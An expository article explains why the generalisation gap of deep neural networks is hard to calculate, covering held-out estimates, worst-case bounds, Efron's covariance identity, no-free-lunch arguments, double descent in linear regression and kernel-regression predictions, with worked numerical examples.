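# Why the generalisation gap of deep networks is hard to calculate, and how worst-case bounds are used as guides

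## What the generalisation gap is and how it is measured

Generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to do well on data it was not trained on. The generalisation gap is the model's error on new data minus its error on its training data. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind current image recognition and language systems, often have enough adjustable numbers to memorise their training data, but their gap is far smaller than that capacity would suggest. Learning theorists have been trying to explain why since the 1990s.

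Nobody can yet derive the average gap of a practical deep network from first principles. Theorists therefore often prove an upper limit on the gap, called a generalisation bound, and use it as a hint about what to measure or change. For large networks, many of these bounds are so high that they rule out no possible gap, and critics doubt that such bounds can serve as guides.

### Training error, population error and the gap

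*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) introduces the subject with a network that sorts photographs by whether they contain a cat. The network's makers label 50,000 photographs and adjust its parameters (its weights) until its answers mostly match the labels. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of photographs at a time and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The theory treats the photographs as independent draws from a fixed but unknown probability distribution D, here something like all the pictures that users might upload.

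Write f for the finished classifier and m for the number of training photographs, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then:

train(f) = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example m) / m

pop(f) = expected loss on a fresh example from D

gap(f) = pop(f) − train(f)

The first quantity is the training error and the second is the population error. If the network mislabels 500 of its 50,000 training photographs, its training error is 1%. If it would mislabel 6% of photographs drawn from D, its population error is 6% and the gap is 5 percentage points. Some papers, including *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018), take the absolute value of the difference and call it the generalisation error. The sign rarely matters, because training usually brings the training error below the population error.

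A classifier can have a small gap and still be useless. For example, a program that answers "no cat" to every input has a gap close to zero. Many modern networks reach a training error of zero, which makes the gap equal to the population error. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) points out that splitting the population error into training error and gap doesn't help in this case, because explaining the gap is exactly as hard as explaining the population error.

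### Measuring the gap with held-out data

The makers can calculate the training error but not the population error, because nobody has access to D. They estimate the population error by testing the classifier on labelled photographs, say 10,000, that were kept out of training. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, justifies this with an exchange argument. Swapping a held-out photograph for a new one from D leaves the classifier unchanged, so on average the held-out error equals the population error. Swapping a training photograph would probably have produced a different classifier, so the training photographs are not interchangeable with new ones. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule gives each photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. Every training photograph is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero however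 bad the rule is on new photographs.

How close is the estimate? Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. For n held-out photographs, the chance that the held-out error understates the population error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this chance equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to run, and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

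pop(f) ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, whose square root is 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. So if the classifier makes 600 mistakes on the 10,000 photographs, we can say with 95% confidence that its population error is at most 7.2%. Its training error is 1%, so the gap is no more than 6.2 points. A margin that holds in both directions uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ) and is 1.36 points. Halving either margin requires four times as many photographs.

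The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the training method. It requires only that the photographs are independent draws from D and that the classifier was fixed without using them. The second requirement rules out using the training error, with m = 50,000, in place of the error on held-out data. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) applies the same rule in simulations and gives the same warning. Seldin compares training to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen, and that shot will overstate the archer's skill. Training similarly chooses one setting of the weights from an enormous number, based on how well each fits the training photographs.

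Held-out data can give a biased score in the same way. If the makers try twenty networks on the 10,000 photographs and keep the best, its score is biased in its favour, and they need a fresh set of photographs to get an unbiased one. Seldin stresses that this problem arises whenever someone has used a set to make a choice, even if it is called a "test set".

With that precaution, the gap of a finished network is easy to measure. But the measurement comes after training, so the makers cannot use it to predict what a wider network would do, or whether another 50,000 photographs would be worth paying for. It also does not explain the result. As Nagarajan observes, it only accounts for good performance on unseen data by good performance on other unseen data, and leaves open how training arrived at weights that suit photographs it never used. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be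 Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) likewise contrasts a validation set, which it calls a post hoc measurement, with a theory that would predict how learning algorithms behave over a wide range of conditions and help people design new ones. Measuring the gap also requires holding out labelled photographs, which are expensive to label and could otherwise have been used for training.

### Average case and worst case

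A theory of the gap could aim to calculate its average or to find a limit that it rarely exceeds. Similarly, a driver going to the airport could ask for the average time on her own route at her usual hour, which takes detailed knowledge of the traffic to work out. Or she could ask for a limit that holds on at least 95 days in 100 for a trip from any address in the city, which requires only the longest route and a pessimistic speed. An average of 35 minutes and a limit of two hours could both be correct, but the limit would be a poor guide to when she should leave.

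For the cat classifier, an average-case analysis calculates the expected gap for a stated distribution of photographs and a stated training procedure, averaging over the random choice of training photographs. A worst-case bound is an upper limit on the gap that holds, with high probability over the training sample, for every case in a stated class of models, distributions or algorithms. "Worst case" refers to the worst case in that class, so the gap may still exceed the bound if the draw of training photographs is unlucky, with a probability given in the bound. The bound's slack is the difference between the bound and the true gap, which is 85 minutes in the driver example.

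Many published bounds, as Gastpar and colleagues set them out, have the form

pop(f) ≤ train(f) + C

where C is a number computed from the trained network and its training data, and most come with few assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm. Nagarajan describes what each approach costs. Researchers who want a precise answer have mostly had to retreat to linear models and particular families of distributions. Those who keep the deep network, and allow almost any distribution, get bounds that are usually nowhere near the true gap.

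Worst-case bounds are not always that loose. The Hoeffding calculation above is a worst-case bound, since it holds for any distribution and any classifier fixed in advance. For a classifier with a true error rate of 6%, the held-out error on 10,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 0.24 percentage points, so a margin of 0.4 points would have been enough, compared with Hoeffding's 1.2. That slack of 0.8 points is acceptable, but slack becomes a problem when a bound must cover every function that training could have produced.

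A deep network is overparameterised when it has many more parameters than training examples and can fit the training set in many ways. Suppose the cat classifier has 5 million parameters and 50,000 training photographs. Some of the parameter settings that fit those photographs also work on new ones, but others fail. Overparameterised networks can even fit labels assigned at random.

A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what guessing guarantees. Tossing a coin for each picture gives an expected error of 50%, so a bound that allows the cat classifier an error of 50% or more is vacuous. A standard bound based on counting parameters, which Nagarajan quotes, limits the gap to the order of √(p/m) for p parameters and m examples. With 100 parameters per example, and ignoring constants, that is √100 = 10, or 1,000 percentage points. The bound is true but rules nothing out, because the gap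 cannot exceed 100 percentage points anyway.

### Language models and single-pass training

Large language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in running text. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most of them go through the text only about once during pretraining, their main training phase. This nearly eliminates the gap, because the training program records the loss on each batch before it updates the weights on that batch. The recorded loss is therefore measured on text that is still new to the model, as it would be with held-out data.

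In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models to work out how large a model should be for a given compute budget. No model got to the end of the corpus, so they used the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that, where a validation loss was available, the smoothed training loss matched it to roughly the validation loss's own sampling error. Strictly, only the running loss, recorded during training, is an unbiased estimate. A finished model scored again on text it has read once may do slightly better than on new text, because it has had one chance to memorise the text.

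Such models are also not overparameterised in the sense given above. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built on their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or twenty per parameter. Remedies for overfitting are not needed in this regime. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that single-pass language models got worse with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network does not depend too closely on its training examples.

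The gap does not measure a model's quality. Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers in two ways for the same number of steps, once on 50,000 images repeated 100 times and once on 5 million synthetic images of the same kind, each seen a single time. The repeated images produced a large gap, while the fresh images removed it largely by keeping the training error higher. Yet the test errors of the two versions stayed close until the network trained on repeated images had nearly finished fitting its training set.

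The gap comes back when training text repeats. Several passes over a corpus can still help a language model, but in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model given 100 passes over a very small corpus reached its lowest validation loss at pass 16 and then got steadily worse. The gap also depends on architecture. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a small plain language model with versions that also had a look-up table of learned entries for recent pairs and triples of tokens. In the versions with tables, training and validation loss diverged abruptly each time the text started again. The plain model's gap stayed small by comparison, even over 20 passes.

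Training data is normally repeated in the stages after pretraining. Fine-tuning, for example, often makes several passes over a small, costly set of examples. When Yu and colleagues trained a table-equipped model on small corpora repeated five times, its gap grew from 0.21 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the loss) to 2.46 on ordinary text, 0.92 on code and 0.68 on mathematics. Freezing the table reduced these gaps to between 0.16 and 0.34. These results come from one unusual architecture, and their size may not carry over to standard models.

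Reinforcement learning also reuses the same prompts many times. The model writes answers, a program often checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run of about 13 passes over a set of programming tasks, in which the reward on held-out tasks was on average below the reward on the training tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on a single mathematics problem. Its accuracy on that problem approached 100% within 100 steps. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, its accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as with a training set of 1,209 problems. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 26 points, even though test accuracy had roughly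 doubled. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers bounds for this setting.

However, one training problem is hardly a sample from the distribution of MATH500, so the 26 points probably mix the generalisation gap with the effect of a change in data. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) separates the two for logic puzzles. After training on one puzzle, models improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types. Only the improvement within the same type is generalisation under the definitions above. The Hoeffding margin also applies only to data from the same distribution. A cat classifier with a held-out error of 6% on daytime photographs may do far worse at night, and testing it on more daytime photographs will not reveal this. Unless a change of distribution is stated, "new data" means fresh examples from the training distribution.

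## Why the average gap has no usable formula for a trained network

The gap of a finished network depends partly on which photographs happened to be in the training set and which random choices the training program made. A theory that predicts the gap in advance has to average over both. This average, called the expected gap, describes a training procedure rather than any single network.

### The expected gap as an average

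Let S be a training set of m independent draws from D, and let r stand for the random choices during training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the batches. Training turns S and r into a classifier f(S, r). Then:

expected gap = average over S and r of [ pop(f(S, r)) − train(f(S, r)) ]

The population error inside the brackets is itself an average over new examples, so calculating the expected gap requires averaging over training sets, training randomness and new examples. *The Method of Gaps* (Perlaza and Zou, 2024) writes the same quantity as an imaginary experiment in which two datasets are drawn independently from the same distribution and a model is trained on one of them. The expected gap is the loss on the other dataset minus the loss on the training dataset, averaged over all such pairs.

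For a classifier chosen without looking at the training sample S, the expected gap is zero, because S then serves as held-out data. A trained network's expected gap therefore comes entirely from how its weights depend on S.

The expected gap can also be a poor guide to the gap of a particular trained network. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error*, a 2021 review, gives a similar example using logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no outcomes. It fits the model to each of 100 simulated sets of outcomes for 200 transplant patients, and estimates the error of each fit by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and fits the model to the rest. The estimates averaged 1.16, fairly close to the true average of 1.07, but they tended to be lower for the sets where the true error was higher. Cross-validation was estimating the average error of the fitting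 procedure rather than the error of each particular fit.

### What blocks the calculation

Both terms of the formula involve D, and nobody can write D down. For the cat classifier, D would have to give the probability of every possible picture together with its label. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) remark that people invented deep learning because it is so hard to write functions such as one that tells dogs from cats using only pixel values. A full description of D would contain such a function, so anyone who had it would not need to train a classifier.

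The second difficulty is that the network is scored on the same sample it was trained on, so the simple analysis of held-out error does not apply. The loss on one training photograph depends on the other 49,999 because the weights were fitted to all of them. Calculating the average gap therefore requires the joint distribution of the sample and the weights.

There is no closed-form expression for a network's weights at the end of training. Each step of gradient descent computes new weights from the old ones, and with batches of 100 photographs and 100 passes through the data, the cat classifier takes 50,000 steps. Its final weights are a nonlinear function of the photographs, made of 50,000 nested steps, each acting on 5 million numbers. Training evaluates this function for one training set, but the expected gap requires averaging over all training sets, and nobody has an expression for the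 final weights that they could average. Knowing that training reaches zero error doesn't help much, because many settings of the weights have zero training error, and which one the network ends up in depends on the path training takes.

The answer also changes with details that look minor. Simon and colleagues compare two training runs of a small network with 200 hidden units, which differ only in a constant that multiplies the network's output. When the constant was 0.1, the weights moved a long way and lined up with the features of the target function, but when it was 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, found that among networks with equal numbers of parameters, the deeper ones were less sensitive to small changes in their training labels. A formula would have to account for the architecture, the starting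 weights, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and the data, and a result for one combination may not carry over to the next.

In principle, the makers could estimate the average gap by training the cat classifier on 100 separate sets of 50,000 photographs and averaging the gaps they measure. That would take 5 million labelled photographs and 100 training runs, and the estimate would hold only for that network and training procedure.

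### Efron's covariance identity

An exact formula covers deep networks, but only in a narrow setting, and some of its terms are hard to evaluate. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, began by observing that a statistician uses the training data twice, to fit the model and then to check it. In one example, he fitted a two-parameter model to 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player, predicting success from the distance of the kick. The model got 31 kicks wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate was only 1.2 percentage points below the true one. When he fitted the model to 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated gap rose to 6.6 points.

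The identity is simplest for squared error. Statisticians write n for the number of training examples, which was m above. Treat the inputs x₁, …, xₙ as fixed, and let each label yᵢ be a true mean plus independent random noise with variance σ². Write ŷᵢ for the fitted model's prediction at xᵢ. "New data" here means new labels y*ᵢ at the same inputs, with fresh noise. Then:

expected gap = (2/n) × [ Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ) ]

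The covariance Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) measures how strongly the prediction ŷᵢ varies with its own label yᵢ. A model that fits the noise in each label has large covariances and a large gap.

The proof starts by expanding the squared error on the new label, (y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)², and on the training label, (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², and subtracting the second from the first. The squared terms cancel on average, because y*ᵢ and yᵢ have the same distribution and ŷᵢ is the same in both. This leaves 2E[yᵢŷᵢ] − 2E[y*ᵢŷᵢ], where E is the expected value. The new label is independent of the prediction, so the last term equals 2E[yᵢ]E[ŷᵢ], and the difference is twice the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the identity needs no assumptions about the model that produced ŷᵢ.

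For least squares with p features, the covariances have a simple form. The vector of predictions is ŷ = Hy, where H is an n × n matrix that depends only on the inputs. The noise in different labels is independent, so Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) is σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of H. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, the diagonal entries add up to exactly p. So:

expected gap = 2σ²p/n

With p = 10, n = 100 and a noise level of σ² = 1, the expected gap is 2 × 10/100 = 0.20. If the true relationship is linear in the ten features, the average error is 0.90 on the training data and 1.10 on new labels.

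The step ŷ = Hy fails for a deep network. The network's prediction for one photograph is a nonlinear function of all the labels, which affect it through thousands of training steps, so no fixed matrix maps the labels to the predictions. The identity still holds, but nobody has an expression for its covariances. Counting parameters becomes inaccurate even for models much simpler than a network. In the transplant simulations, the logistic regression had 17 parameters, but the sum that replaces p averaged about 23.

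If the noise is normally distributed and the prediction varies smoothly with the labels, Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) equals σ² times the expected derivative of ŷᵢ with respect to yᵢ. This derivative is the rate at which a prediction would change if its label were changed slightly and the network retrained. Gao and Jojic worked out a similar derivative for classification networks by following each step of stochastic gradient descent. But their exact method must store the derivative of every weight with respect to every training label. For the cat classifier, that is 5 million × 50,000, or 250 billion numbers, all of which change at every step.

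They therefore estimated the derivatives by adding a tiny perturbation to the labels, retraining and comparing the predictions. The sum of the derivatives, called the degrees of freedom, equals p for least squares. For their deep networks it was far below the number of parameters, on some datasets by several orders of magnitude. When they used it to correct the training error, it helped them choose between models about as well as cross-validation did, with less computing.

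Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, still rely on refitting. They flip a few labels at a time, refitting the network each time, until every label has been flipped, and then repeat the cycle. In one test case, with 200 examples and a 26-parameter network (three inputs and five hidden units), 100 repetitions require between 1,000 and 20,000 fits, depending on how many labels they flip at once. Such estimates can replace a held-out set, but they require the training runs whose outcome a formula was supposed to predict.

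### Fixed inputs and networks that fit every label

The identity also describes only new labels at the training inputs, whereas the cat classifier has to deal with new photographs. More computing would not remove this limitation. For least squares with normally distributed inputs, the 2021 review gives a correction that replaces the factor 2 in 2σ²p/n with 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). In the example with 10 features, this raises the expected gap only from 0.20 to 0.21, but with 90 features and the same 100 examples, it raises the gap from 1.8 to 10.9.

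The difference is greatest for models that fit every training label exactly, as many overparameterised networks do. For such a model ŷᵢ = yᵢ, each covariance is σ², and the identity gives a gap of 2σ² however the model behaves between the training inputs. Patil and colleagues contrast a well-behaved model of this kind with a wild one. The identity gives both the same gap, even though, with enough data, the well-behaved model's error on new inputs can approach σ², the lowest possible, while the wild model's error can be far higher.

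Patil and colleagues define a new version of the degrees of freedom for new inputs that separates the two. It is useful for comparing the complexity of models, but it cannot be used to calculate the gap because it is calculated from an estimate of the prediction error.

### The method of gaps

Perlaza and Zou derive exact expressions that are not restricted to squared error or to fixed inputs. They treat a training procedure as a rule that assigns to each training set a probability distribution over weights. Their main point of comparison is the Gibbs algorithm, which picks weights w at random with probability proportional to

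Q(w) × exp(−train(w)/λ)

Here Q is a preference among weights fixed before training, and λ is a positive number called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the choice on weights with a low training error. For this algorithm:

expected gap = λ × (I + L)

I is the mutual information between the weights and the training set, and L is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards). Both use relative entropy to compare the distribution of weights after training on one particular set with the distribution averaged over all training sets, but they take the two distributions in opposite orders. Both are zero when the weights do not depend on the training set.

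The equation can be checked by hand in a small example. The training set is one toss of a fair coin, and the two possible models are "always heads" and "always tails". A wrong prediction has a loss of 1, the temperature is 1 and Q gives both models equal probability. The Gibbs algorithm then has probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731, of picking the model that matches the toss. Its expected training error is 0.269 and its population error is 0.5, so the expected gap is 0.231. On the other side of the equation, I is 0.111 and L is 0.120, which also add up to 0.231.

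For any other algorithm that meets some technical conditions, the expression has an extra term that compares the algorithm with the Gibbs algorithm. If that term is small, λ(I + L) approximates the gap well.

None of this makes the gap easier to calculate. An identity helps with a calculation only if one side is easier to evaluate than the other. The formula 2σ²p/n contains two counts and a noise level that a statistician can estimate. I and L depend on the distribution of trained weights averaged over all training sets. The coin has only two training sets and two models, but for the cat classifier, someone would need the distribution of the final weights for every possible set of 50,000 photographs and the probability of each set under D, which are the same unknowns that prevented the original calculation.

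Perlaza and Zou write that their expressions "should not be interpreted as computational formulas". They offer the expressions as a way to understand the gap, for instance by linking it to the statistical problem of deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. Other researchers use mutual information to derive upper limits on the gap.

### Why a formula must contain facts about the data

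The no-free-lunch theorem, associated with David Wolpert, rules out a formula that calculates the expected gap from the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples without using D.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the no-free-lunch theorem with a short proof. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and k possible labels, and every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely. Then every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on the inputs outside its training set, or 50% for two labels, because the label of an unseen input is independent of all the labels the algorithm has seen.

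Two unseen photographs, for example, have four equally likely labellings: both cats, only the first, only the second, or neither. A classifier that answers "cat" to both makes 0, 1, 1 and 2 mistakes respectively, an average of one mistake in two photographs. A classifier that answers "cat" and then "no cat" makes 1, 0, 2 and 1, the same average.

Suppose a network fits its training labels perfectly. If the labels are random, it will misclassify half of the unseen photographs, so its gap will be 50 percentage points. The same network, trained in the same way on the same number of correctly labelled photographs, might have a gap of 6 points. A formula that contains no information about the labels must give the same number in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

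*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a general formula for an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two lists, each with one entry for every possible target function. Matching entries are multiplied and the results are added up. One list describes the algorithm, and the other describes how probable each target is. The performance can't be calculated without those probabilities.

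Critics object to the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. The 2011 paper itself says that this amounts to assuming that the training data contain no evidence about anything else. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) compares the situation to labelling each example by a coin toss, and concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes such cases. Textbooks often give another version of the theorem, which concerns the worst case rather than the average. In that worst case, the inputs are spread evenly over all possibilities, and an algorithm can fail unless its training set covers at least half of them. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that real data are unlikely to look like this. If one knows that the data have low Rényi entropy, meaning that they are concentrated on relatively few inputs, the original theorem no longer applies.

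These objections are good reasons not to conclude that learning is hopeless, but each relies on a fact about the data, so none of them gives a formula that works without data. Simon and colleagues list some facts that might matter. Many kinds of images and sounds have frequency spectra that follow power laws, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and both images and text seem to be built from parts in a hierarchy. Nobody has yet shown which of these facts, in what form, would be enough to calculate the gap of a practical network.

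### Complexity, not secrecy

Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." The architecture, training examples, loss and update rule are all explicit, and a researcher can record every weight and gradient at every step. Engineers wrote the governing equations, whereas researchers in many other sciences have to infer theirs from observations. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle, because the equations are nonlinear, they link millions or billions of quantities, and their solution depends in subtle ways on the settings of the training run.

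This is right about training, but it does not extend to the data distribution D, which Simon and colleagues themselves describe as unknown. They say that data have so far "defied simple characterization". A researcher who could follow every weight exactly would still need to know how the training photographs relate to the ones users will upload next year.

Their distinction affects what to expect from future theory. A hidden mechanism might never be found, but the average behaviour of a complicated system is sometimes simple. Physicists cannot follow every molecule in a gas, yet the gas law predicts its pressure well. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to likewise make accurate average-case predictions of a few coarse quantities. To those who point to decades of failed attempts, they reply that the large networks worth studying are recent, and that experiments on them are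 inexpensive and precise.

The open problems that Simon and colleagues list are roughly what a formula for the gap still lacks. Researchers have no general solvable model of a network that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs, although they have solved simpler cases exactly. They also lack an adequate theory of natural data, and they cannot reliably predict how fast the loss of a realistic network will fall as the model or the dataset grows. Engineers find that the loss follows a power law, but they have to measure its exponent by training a series of models. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve these problems within the next decade.

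## Models in which the average gap can be calculated

There is no general formula for the gap because the data distribution is unknown and the final weights can't be written down. Theorists can calculate the average gap for models that avoid both problems. The simplest is linear regression on random inputs, which shows some of the odd behaviour of overparameterised networks.

### Minimum-norm linear regression

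Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, study n training examples, each with p features and a label:

y = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + noise

The noise has variance σ², and r² = β₁² + … + βₚ² measures the strength of the signal. In the simplest version, the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Least squares finds the coefficients with the lowest training error. There is one such set if p is below n, but if p is above n, infinitely many sets fit every label exactly. The minimum-norm rule then selects the set whose squares have the smallest sum. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if every coefficient starts at zero, so the rule describes what training would produce.

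Let γ = p/n, and let the excess error be the population error minus σ², the part that no model can avoid. As n and p grow with γ held fixed:

excess error = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1

excess error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

The gap also requires the training error. Below γ = 1 it is σ²(1 − γ), because a fit with p coefficients absorbs a share p/n of the noise. Above γ = 1 it is zero. For σ² = 1 and r² = 5:

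| γ = p/n | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error | Training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 0 | 11.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0 | 5.61 |

The gap is the excess error, plus 1 for the noise in new labels, minus the training error. The formulas are limits for large n, but they are fairly close for small samples. With 90 features and 100 examples, the corrected version of Efron's formula gave 10.9, and the large-n formula here gives 9.9.

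### The peak and the second descent

The error in the noise column causes the peak at γ = 1. With a single training example and p normally distributed features, the smallest coefficients that fit the label are proportional to the features, and a noise term ε in the label adds an error of ε²/(x₁² + … + xₚ²). With one feature, x₁ can be so close to zero that fitting the noise takes a very large coefficient, and the average error is infinite. With 12 features, the sum of squares is rarely small, and the noise adds an average error of σ²/10.

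Similarly, when the number of features p is close to the number of examples n, the training inputs usually hardly vary in some direction, and fitting the noise in that direction takes very large coefficients. Once p exceeds n, adding features lets the fit spread over more, smaller coefficients, so the error from noise falls again.

The error from missed signal instead grows with γ = p/n. The minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the n training inputs, which span only n of the p dimensions. On average it captures a fraction n/p of the signal, and the missed remainder adds r²(1 − 1/γ) to the error.

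In double descent, a model's error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Experimenters had seen this in neural networks and random forests, and Hastie and colleagues showed that it occurs in ordinary least squares. In the table, the second descent ends near γ = 1.8. After that, the excess error climbs towards 5, the value for a model that always predicts zero. With these features, the error is lowest at a γ below 1, so this version of double descent doesn't explain why very large networks do well.

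Other assumptions about the data can change that. If each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, every new feature adds information about them, and the error can keep falling as p grows without limit. The √(p/m) bound, which is based on counting parameters, rises as p grows even when the error falls in this way.

The peak also depends on fitting the labels exactly. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients. When the features are independent, ridge regression with the right penalty has a lower error than the minimum-norm rule at every γ. But in the model with hidden variables and many features, the best penalty is close to zero.

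All of these results take the features as given. Hastie and colleagues point out that a neural network learns its features and its predictions together, and that this could change the behaviour significantly.

### From wide networks to kernel regression

The regression results apply almost directly to a network whose weights barely change during training. Its output is approximately its starting output plus a sum over the weights, where each term is the change in a weight times the output's sensitivity to that weight. These sensitivities depend only on the input and the starting weights, so they act as fixed features, one for each weight. Training is then linear regression with far more features than examples.

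With the usual scaling of the starting weights, this description becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide. The network then computes the same function as kernel regression, which predicts a label from the similarity between a new input and each training input. The similarity function, or kernel, is here the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies the two inputs' sensitivities weight by weight and adds up the products.

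*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives a formula for the average error of kernel regression with any kernel and data distribution. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent result more simply. Both papers split the target function into components called eigenfunctions, which the kernel and the data distribution determine. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which measures how readily the kernel learns it, and a weight vᵢ in the target function.

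The calculation begins with a number κ that solves

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

where δ is the ridge penalty. The share of component i that the kernel learns, its learnability, is Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). Then:

population error = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) × [ Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ² ]

training error = (δ/nκ)² × population error

Subtracting the expected training error from the expected test error gives the expected gap. If p components have equal eigenvalues and the penalty shrinks to zero, these equations reproduce the regression formulas and the training errors in the table.

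For example, suppose a kernel has 1,000 components with eigenvalue 9 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 1/9, and there are 1,000 training examples, no noise and no penalty. Then κ = 1 solves the first equation, since each component has learnability 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, and these sum to 1,000 over all the components. The training error is zero, so the gap equals the test error. With the same model, inputs and sample size, a target of total squared weight 1 has a gap of 0.056 if it lies entirely in the first group and 4.5 if it lies entirely in the second.

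Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that the learnabilities add up to n for any kernel when there is no penalty. A kernel can therefore get better at some functions only by getting worse at others. This result is a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem, because it averages over one set of basic functions instead of over every possible labelling.

### Tests on real data

Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a two-layer tangent kernel to tell 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s, and the predicted error curves agreed closely with averages over 50 trials. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but more of the 0-versus-1 target lay in the components with the largest eigenvalues, which is why that task took fewer examples to learn. The formula also matched the error of regression with another kernel on CIFAR-10, a set of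 small colour photographs.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared their predictions with real networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, and found good agreement on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their equations also explain the experiment in which Nakkiran and colleagues compared training on repeated images with training on fresh ones. Stopping training early has much the same effect as a large ridge penalty. With a large penalty, δ/nκ is close to 1, so the gap is small and extra examples make little difference. Later in training, the ratio falls towards zero and the gap grows to equal the population error.

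These successes required knowledge of the data. Calculating the eigenfunctions requires the full data distribution, but in practice researchers approximate them from a large sample. They then need the labels to find the weights vᵢ. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) reduced what has to be measured. For kernels that do not change when all inputs are rotated together, they replaced the true eigenfunctions with Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to normally distributed data, and calculated the eigenvalues from the covariances between pixels.

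They proved this approximation in two limiting cases for Gaussian data, in which every weighted sum of pixels is normally distributed. Photographs are not Gaussian, but the method still predicted the error on CIFAR-5m (synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet. It used only the covariances and an estimate of how the labels split into polynomials. So for this type of learner, a short summary of D can be enough to predict the error, even though nobody can write down the full distribution.

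### Where the kernel theory stops

Most practical networks don't stay close to their starting weights. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and trained its tangent kernels on the same images. The test error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the kernel of the infinitely wide network and 0.185 for the kernel of the actual network at its starting weights. Ten times as much data would cut the network's error by about 51%, and the kernels' errors by about 39% and 35% respectively.

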